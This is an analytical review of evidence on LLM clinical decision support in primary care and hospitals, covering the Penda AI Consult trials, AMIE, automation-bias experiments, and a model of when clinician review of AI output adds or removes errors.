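The researchers picked these patients because the clinic physicians had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful, or one version as much better than the other. The clinic physicians' ratings were bound to be extreme, so the gap between 63% and 93% means little. The disagreement about whether the advice helped is more informative.

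Most of the difference between the two groups' ratings seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians valued this more than the clinic physicians did. The academics had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risk. Or the clinic physicians may have learned from talking to the patients that more treatment was unlikely to work. The study doesn't establish which group was right, but it shows that reviewers who see only the records can rate the same advice more favourably than physicians who talked to the patients.

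Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on either group's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. After seeing the LLM's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the LLM had told the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection after seeing the advice, and only one of each was positive. The advice did not significantly change how often patients would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions.

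The tests also showed a weakness in using the clinic physicians as the standard. About 11% of patients in the anaemia analysis had abnormal results, but the physicians' own plans left out the test for nearly all of them.

### Why the advice did not help more

The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each change would bring the plan closer to the clinic physician's. About 53% of the changes would have moved the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear.

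Health workers could have made the suggestions useful by accepting the good ones and rejecting the bad ones, but they were only slightly more likely to follow a suggestion that moved the plan towards the physician's (37%) than one that moved it away (34%). Of the suggestions they followed, 58% were improvements by this measure, compared with 53% of all suggestions.

The LLM might have given better advice if the health workers had recorded more. To test this, the researchers reran the LLM with the physician's description of each patient's symptoms and examination in place of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. So incomplete notes explain only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes also lacked something important.

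A hospital might get different results. The health workers had three-year diplomas and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Hospital doctors might be better at rejecting bad advice. The researchers tested only one prototype, and a newer model may give better advice. The study is also a working paper that has not gone through peer review. Because the clinic physicians treated every patient in their usual way, the study measured the quality of the plans, not how patients would have fared under them.

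## Do patients do better when clinicians use accurate AI?

Correct advice helps a patient only if somebody uses it. The models that outscored the ward doctors in Bassett and colleagues' Johannesburg study could not have helped the patients, who had already left hospital. In live use, a clinician has to see the advice in time, believe it and act on it. The test or treatment has to be available and change the course of the illness. The advice must also tell the clinician something new, since an alert about a clot the doctor has already found makes no difference.

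In the embolism example, the AI found 90 of the 100 clots and the doctors, working alone, found 80. Suppose the doctors missed 15 of the 90 clots the AI found. The table shows what happens to those 15 patients, again with invented numbers.

| Step | Patients left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flags a clot that the doctor would have missed | 15 | |
| The doctor sees the alert in time | 12 | 3 went home before anyone opened it |
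| The doctor believes it | 9 | The doctor dismissed 3, having seen many false alarms |
| The doctor orders a scan | 8 | The doctor forgot 1 on a busy shift |
| The hospital can scan and treat the patient | 7 | 1 came at night, when no scanner was running |
| Treatment changes the outcome | 3 | 4 had small clots that would have done no harm |

An AI that finds 15 extra clots therefore helps three patients. The 180 patients it wrongly flags go through the same steps. Some will have a needless scan, and a doctor who starts heparin before the result arrives could cause a bleed.

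### Fewer errors in the records

AI Consult, a tool belonging to Penda Health, has been studied in both a large review of records and a randomised trial. Penda is a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas see most of the patients.

The first version failed at the early steps. Officers had to click a button to get feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also ignored much of the correct advice.

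Penda then rebuilt the tool so that GPT-4o reads the notes in the background each time an officer finishes a section. Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open, and a red alert is a pop-up the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

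Korom and colleagues compared officers who had the new version with officers who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. For every 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and 7 fewer had a treatment error. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool.

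In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which reviewers could judge only from the officers' notes. A tool that prompts officers to write more would reduce the errors reviewers found even if the officers asked patients the same questions as before. All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

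### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult more rigorously in the same clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged these events without knowing which group the patient was in.

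Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI before adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, and 23% lower after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures probably point in opposite directions because the trial randomised officers, not patients, which left the two patient groups unevenly spread across the 16 clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, that would raise the AI group's overall failure rate. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

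| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Here AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the clinic with sicker patients. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, since Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give failure rates by clinic. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

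The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for where patients were treated. But the effect changes direction with the adjustment, so it is weak evidence of benefit. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more, so it includes the possibility of no effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and they conclude that a large effect is unlikely. The result is evidence against a benefit that big. Still, treatment fails for only about 20 patients in 1,000 in this setting, so preventing even five failures would be worthwhile, and the trial doesn't rule that out.

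The AI group again had better records. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate that group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. However, the software let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the model's writing.

Treatment changed less than the notes did. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the model's running cost of 4 cents.

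Few patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment: 23 of 132 (17%) in the AI group and 36 of 153 (24%) in the other group. Some officers may have been right to wait for a second reading. But if few diagnoses lead to treatment, diagnosing more patients will do little to lower patients' blood pressure.

### A benefit too rare or too slow to measure

Trial co-author Alastair Denniston reasonably defends the tool by pointing out that many common illnesses clear up with little or no treatment (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). Better reasoning by the clinician may then change outcomes only slightly. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*,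 2026).

Michigan Public also describes a case in which an alert led to treatment. A four-month-old boy came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

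If the boy had gone home undiagnosed and recovered from his cold, a 14-day follow-up would probably have counted the visit as a success. Two weeks is also far too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and may have shared what they learned, which could have hidden a benefit. Penda's regular audits and feedback could have hidden one too, because they had probably already removed some of the errors that the tool could have caught.

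The same limits could hide harm. Among the patients analysed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues found no event they could attribute to the tool, but they warn that the trial does not establish equal safety. If the trial was too small to reveal a benefit, it can't prove that the tool causes no rare harm.

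### What the red alerts show about unsupervised use

Agweyu and colleagues also had their panel of physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

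These figures show that a lot of good advice in the alerts did not affect the decisions. They seem to support Emanuel and colleagues' view that the human makes the AI worse, but they are much weaker evidence that the AI could have worked well without the officer.

The model had raised a serious concern in all 1,000 cases, so the sample excluded any case where it showed a green tick next to a dangerous plan. The 91.8% is therefore closer to a positive predictive value than a sensitivity, and it doesn't measure what the model missed. In autonomous use, nobody would catch those misses or stop the system from acting on any of the 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice.

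The model also relied on what the officer had asked, found and written down, which an unsupervised system would have to obtain itself. The panel judged the officers from documents, so it may have missed things an officer knew, such as that a patient could not pay for a test or had already tried the drug. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that physicians who read only the notes rated AI advice more favourably than physicians who had examined the patients.

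The officers' poor use of the alerts did not obviously harm their patients, who did about as well as the patients of officers who received no alerts. Most alerts may have concerned things that make no difference within two weeks, or the officers may have lost the benefit by only partly following the advice. A trial could separate these explanations by adding a group in which the advice takes effect unless the officer objects.

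### Trials with hospital doctors

In RAPIDx AI, the largest of these hospital trials, a decision-support tool also improved care without measurably improving outcomes. The trial took place in the emergency departments of 12 Australian hospitals. The tool interpreted raised levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Medicom reports that the trial included 3,029 patients and that the tool was mainly meant to distinguish heart attacks caused by a blocked artery from other kinds of heart injury.

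The tool made doctors more likely to prescribe drugs supported by evidence and to choose suitable patients for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reported that the tool did not reduce heart attacks, deaths from heart disease or unplanned readmissions for heart problems. The investigators followed patients for six months, and these outcomes are far more common in such patients than serious events are in a Nairobi clinic. Short follow-up and rare events therefore explain less of the lack of improvement here than they do for AI Consult. One investigator said in Medical Xpress (2024) that doctors would probably have to adopt the tool's advice more widely before outcomes improved.

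Getting doctors to keep using a tool is hard. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* is a pilot study from August 2026 in the emergency department of a specialist hospital. Clinicians used the system less and less over four weeks, although the researchers judged its introduction safe.

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM system certified for sale in Europe as a medical product. The investigators gave 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Physicians with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case on average, and the others took 206. Accuracy was almost the same, at 33.3% with the system and 35.0% without it, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026).

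Doctors in the comparison group could use any resource except an LLM, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that both groups started at about 23% and gained 11 or 12 percentage points from their respective tools. So the AI helped, but no more than ordinary reference works did.

The problem in ALLIANCE began with the advice, since Prof. Valmed alone was right in only 33.3% of cases. The trial therefore can't show what doctors would do with a more accurate system. It is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it involved no patients. The time saved is an advantage only if the faster answer is no worse for the patient, and three written cases are too few to establish that.

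Other studies have been more positive. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine, cites an analysis of 13 studies with 22,641 participants, in which 85% reported better cardiovascular outcomes. Seven of the studies were randomised. But the outcomes ranged from deaths to blood pressure and whether patients took their medicines, and counting positive studies gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large trial. The analysis is good evidence that AI can improve some steps in heart care, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

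AI is more likely to help when few steps separate its advice from the benefit to the patient. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, suggests that emergency departments have adopted AI most readily where delay does measurable harm and earlier recognition leads directly to treatment. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of one such use in several South Korean hospitals. The trial will introduce the AI in stages, in random order, and has no results yet.

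### A chatbot that takes the patient's history

In all these trials, a clinician gathered the information first. Google's AMIE, a chatbot built on its Gemini models, questions patients directly. Google had already tested it on actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, each patient had a text chat with AMIE, which asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician was meant to read the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to.

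AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 patients who completed both steps (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). These figures may be somewhat too high because, for 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis and the clinician who made it could have read AMIE's list first. AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw. Physicians who graded AMIE's and the clinicians' plans blind found no significant difference in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better because of AMIE.

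One of seven board-certified internal medicine physicians supervised each chat live over a video call. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was in danger, if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop, or if what AMIE said could cause clinical harm. Afterwards, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors stepped in to comment in three. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Two of the three comments concerned emergencies, even though clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. The researchers had also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental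 health complaints, but two such issues came up during chats because the booking listed a different reason for the visit. A hundred completed chats are too few to reveal a danger that arises once in several hundred, and every patient had a physician watching the chat and an appointment with a clinician afterwards.

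## Does a clinician who reviews the AI's output make it safer?

The physicians who watched AMIE's chats had to correct very little, so a hospital might question whether it needs them. Emanuel and colleagues argue that a doctor who corrects a superior AI will probably make care worse. If they are right, a hospital that keeps a reviewer to make such an AI safer is probably harming its patients.

### Why a second opinion can lower accuracy

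When a doctor and an AI disagree about a patient, the final answer will be right only if the doctor can tell which of them is wrong. A doctor who is better than the AI at the task often can, but one who is worse will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. As the AI improves, the doctor will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements. Emanuel made this argument to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

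Much of the evidence comes from outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to June 2023, at least 20 of them medical. According to Medical Economics, adding AI helped people who were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Given its dates, the analysis can include few studies of doctors using LLMs.

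Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that the teams scored seven percentage points higher than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

These results don't show that the clinicians made the AI worse, because a team can outperform the AI without outperforming the clinician. If an AI scored 80%, a specialist 90% and the two together 88%, the team would fail on this measure, but removing the specialist would lower the score by eight points. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, found that doctors working with LLMs did not always outperform the LLM alone, and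 described the evidence as highly uncertain.

The essay gives two reasons why doctors might do harm. One is that they lose skill as they rely on AI. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, Medical Economics reports, and it is strongest among experts. The clinical officers in Kenya who ignored many good alerts fit this description, but the problem in Kano was that health workers accepted good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate.

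Emanuel and colleagues also compare medicine to chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone were better than the best teams of humans and programs. But a chess program is given the whole position, while a medical AI may lack a fact that the doctor learned at the bedside.

### Three trials of doctors, AI and both together

Three randomised trials report results for doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same medical cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested diagnosis with GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) used the same model to test decisions about treatment and further tests. Google's *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff and colleagues; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested an early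 version of AMIE on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Trial | Doctors | Cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 | 6 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 92 | 5 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 | 302 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In all three trials, the doctors without AI could use the internet and standard reference works.

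The diagnosis trial offers the strongest support for the essay. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 30), while giving doctors access to it raised their scores by only 2 points (−4 to 8). The interval for GPT-4 alone is wide because the researchers ran it just three times on six cases. Doctors earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for the findings that supported or opposed it, and for their next steps, so the scores don't measure how often the diagnosis was right.

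In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. They scored 0.9 points lower, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors with GPT-4 may have scored higher than doctors without it partly because they wrote more.

McDuff and colleagues recorded each doctor's list of possible diagnoses before and after the doctor got help from AMIE or ordinary search. Doctors added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases with AMIE, about twice as many as with search (37). They dropped it about as often with AMIE (11 cases) as with search (12). Even with AMIE's help, they left out many correct diagnoses that AMIE alone would have listed.

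This trial also appears to be the source of the physicians' score of 15.9% that Emanuel and colleagues compare with o3's 60%. That score is how often McDuff and colleagues' doctors put the right diagnosis first before they looked anything up. With search, the figure was 24.3%.

### Assistance and oversight

The doctors in these trials worked on a case and could consult the AI. Nobody asked them to check the AI's finished answer for dangerous errors before it took effect. The trials therefore measured assistance, and their results don't automatically apply to oversight.

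The difference matters most in the diagnosis trial. GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once before. Many may never have seen answers as good as the ones the researchers got. A reviewer, by contrast, starts with the AI's answer, and would have scored 92% by approving every answer without reading it.

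The trial gave physicians an AI, and their scores did not fall. Andrew Parsons, one of its authors, nevertheless said in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that adding a physician had reduced accuracy. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, partly because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every vignette.

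*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing clinician review, using the same vignettes and scoring scheme as the diagnosis trial. It gave 70 clinicians a customised GPT-4 that analysed each case itself, compared its analysis with the clinician's and listed where they disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher.

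The large gap in the earlier trial shrank to between two and five points when the software showed clinicians the AI's analysis. This suggests much of the gap came from how doctors had used the chatbot, though the trial was too small to rule out that clinicians still made the AI's answers slightly worse.

### Replies to the essay and the authors' interests

Several doctors have objected to the essay's reliance on simulated cases. Southwick reports that, for this reason, Topol says the claim that AI outperforms doctors "remains unproven". Ranji cites the Kenyan trial and adds that measures of quality often miss trust, communication and unintended harm. These objections also apply to the belief that review protects patients, because a doctor approving the AI's output doesn't prove that care is better.

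Other critics focus on the doctors in the trials. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* notes that results like these contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person with a computer outperforms either alone. But it adds that many participants had never used an advanced generative AI system. Practice might help, although Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit even among doctors who used the chatbot more than once a month.

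The oncologist Vinay Prasad accepts that doctors could override an AI and harm patients, but sees little use in arguing about predictions. A reader commenting on his post raises a more specific objection. Someone has already made sure that the facts in a vignette are complete and true, so a doctor has few mistakes to correct. On a ward, the doctor may be the only one who checks whether the record is right, for example by asking a patient whether an old diagnosis copied from note to note was ever confirmed. Doctors in the trials had no chance to make such checks.

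The essay also comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Several of the cited studies tested models from OpenAI, in which Vinod Khosla was an early investor. According to Southwick, Neal Khosla wrote that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and suggests pairing each with a rebuttal by someone who doesn't. The AMA, which opposes autonomous AI, represents doctors whose work is at stake. These interests are a reason to check both sides' evidence, but they don't make either side wrong.

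### When review adds more errors than it removes

The balance between errors caught and errors added can also be written in rates, which shows how it shifts as the AI improves. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and h the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer catches 30% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs.

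| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Review lowers the error rate only if the AI's own error rate, e, is greater than h ÷ (c + h), which is 6.25% here. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. With Emanuel's 99.9% accurate AI, this reviewer would increase errors about twentyfold.

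This supports the essay's argument only if c and h stay the same as the AI improves. Doctors who have seen an AI get many cases right will probably override it less often. That would lower h, though they may also catch fewer errors. If c stayed at 30% and h were always a fifth of e, review would reduce errors however accurate the AI became. Both values also depend on the reviewer. A doctor who has examined the patient knows things the AI does not, and can catch more errors without necessarily spoiling more correct answers.

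Weighting errors by harm can reverse the answer. Suppose a severe error, such as sending home a patient with a large clot, does as much harm as 20 minor ones, such as an unnecessary blood test. The next table uses the same c and h but different assumptions about which errors the reviewers catch and add. Reviewer A works with the 3% AI, catches 8 of its 10 severe errors and one minor error, and adds 19 minor errors. Reviewer B works with the 10% AI, catches 30 minor errors but no severe ones, and adds 5 severe and 13 minor errors.

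| Per 1,000 outputs | 3% AI alone | 3% AI with reviewer A | 10% AI alone | 10% AI with reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 10 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Minor errors | 20 | 38 | 90 | 73 |
| All errors | 30 | 40 | 100 | 88 |
| Harm, in minor errors | 220 | 78 | 290 | 373 |

Reviewer A increases the number of errors by a third but cuts harm by nearly two-thirds, while Reviewer B reduces errors but increases harm. In general, review reduces harm if e × c × (average harm of an error caught) exceeds (1 − e) × h × (average harm of an error added).

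### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many AI errors doctors catch by adding errors to the AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each had six vignettes and optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

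Physicians who had access to the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average includes the three cases with good advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

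The trial is good evidence of automation bias, but it does not show that doctors are useless as a safeguard. Physicians in the flawed group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the flawed group was right in roughly 54% to 62% of the flawed ones, depending on whether one uses the adjusted or the raw difference. An AI acting alone could have got all three flawed cases wrong. But some physicians may have avoided the errors by not reading the advice, and errors in half the cases may have made others suspicious. On a ward where the AI is almost always right, doctors might pay less attention.

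The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy to below the unaided level. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a breast screening experiment in which readers' accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 45.5% when the AI's rating was wrong.

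In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes could also be similar because the doctors paid little attention to the chatbot, in which case they would not benefit from its advice either. The similarity also doesn't show that the doctors would notice the chatbot's errors.

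A study in which the AI makes no errors can't test whether clinicians catch them. For example, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians in Turkey 20 chest X-rays, first without and then with an AI's markings. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. In 339 responses to subtle cases, physicians first answered that there was no pneumothorax. After seeing the AI's mark, they chose a CT scan in 211 of those responses (62%).

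Every AI output in the study was correct, so a physician who trusted the AI blindly would have made no mistakes. The study therefore can't measure c, as Cırıl and colleagues acknowledge. It does offer some evidence about the opposite mistake, which is ignoring a correct output. In the other 128 responses, physicians who had missed a pneumothorax still did not choose a scan after the AI had correctly marked it. The numbers are rough because 30% of all the responses were inconsistent, such as those in which a physician reported a pneumothorax and then said the AI had persuaded them to drop the scan.

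### Loss of skill

A reviewer who never practises the task may become worse at finding the AI's mistakes. The essay cites a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Medical Economics reports that the study documented a loss of skill among endoscopists exposed to AI assistance. Spotting growths on a moving image differs from checking a written diagnosis, so the size of any loss in colonoscopy would be a poor guide to the loss in other kinds of review.

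In the model, if loss of skill reduced c from 30% to 20% and h stayed at 2%, review would reduce errors only if the AI's error rate exceeded 9.1%, up from 6.25%. Review at a hospital could therefore go from reducing errors to adding them even though the AI had not changed. A trial lasting an hour, like those by Goh and colleagues, can't detect this.

Emanuel and colleagues treat doctors' loss of skill as a reason to expect AI alone to become better than AI with a doctor reviewing it. Loss of skill is also a reason for caution about removing the reviewer, because hospitals may later need doctors who can diagnose without AI. Emanuel told Southwick that health systems will still need such doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. Doctors who stop reviewing the output would presumably lose the skill faster. Having them diagnose some cases without AI could slow this, but those patients would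 miss any benefit the AI offers.

### Better ways to review

One remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This gives them something to compare it with and lets the hospital see when they changed their minds. Everett and colleagues tested this order and found no clear advantage. Overall scores were similar, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

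That result doesn't show which order is better for oversight. The AI did well on these vignettes and the researchers planted no errors, so clinicians would tend to score higher in whichever order encouraged them to follow it, but their independent judgment is most valuable when the AI is wrong. Even in this trial, among clinicians who gave their opinion first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view but fell in 12.

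The order affected the AI as well. Its list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of a sample of cases when it received the clinician's opinion with the case, but in only 3% when it worked first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the clinician's view but withhold it from the AI until the AI has answered.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also reports, from the 52-study analysis, that teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed work to the other. Signing off a finished AI report resembles a hand-off, so it may be one of the weaker forms of review.

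Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians trained in using AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, with errors planted in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other LLMs. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

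The warnings may work less well on an AI's own errors than on the ones researchers planted, which other LLMs may spot easily. When a misleading record causes one LLM to make a mistake, the others may make the same mistake and approve it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing an AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

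A hospital could also try to stop reviewers from changing correct answers to wrong ones, for example by requiring a second doctor to agree before anyone overrides the AI. Suppose this cut the share of correct answers that reviewers spoil (h) from 2% to 0.5%, and the share of errors they catch (c) from 30% to 25%. Review would then lower the error rate from the AI's 3% to about 2.7%, instead of raising it to 4.0%. To find the real values, researchers would have to give reviewers finished outputs from the AI in use, with a known number of errors among them, and count both the errors they caught and the correct answers they changed.

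## How many cases would show that less oversight is safe?

A hospital that wants to drop a review step needs to compare how often seriously harmful errors reach patients now with how often they would with less review. The rate with less review has to be no higher than the current rate, or higher only by an amount the hospital has agreed to accept. It doesn't have to be zero, because current care also has errors, some of them caused by waiting for a busy doctor.

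### Why average accuracy is not enough

Two AI systems could each be right about 950 of 1,000 breathless patients but make different errors. If the first requested 48 needless scans and missed 2 large clots, while the second requested 30 needless scans and missed 20 large clots, both would be 95% accurate. Without review, though, the second would send home ten times as many patients with large clots.

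Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) reported a real difference of this kind in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. Radiologists' reports from four Danish hospitals had missed the abnormality on 158 of 1,231 abnormal chest X-rays. The researchers set a commercial AI to miss the same number, and a radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a radiologist's report.

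| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All | 158 | 158 |

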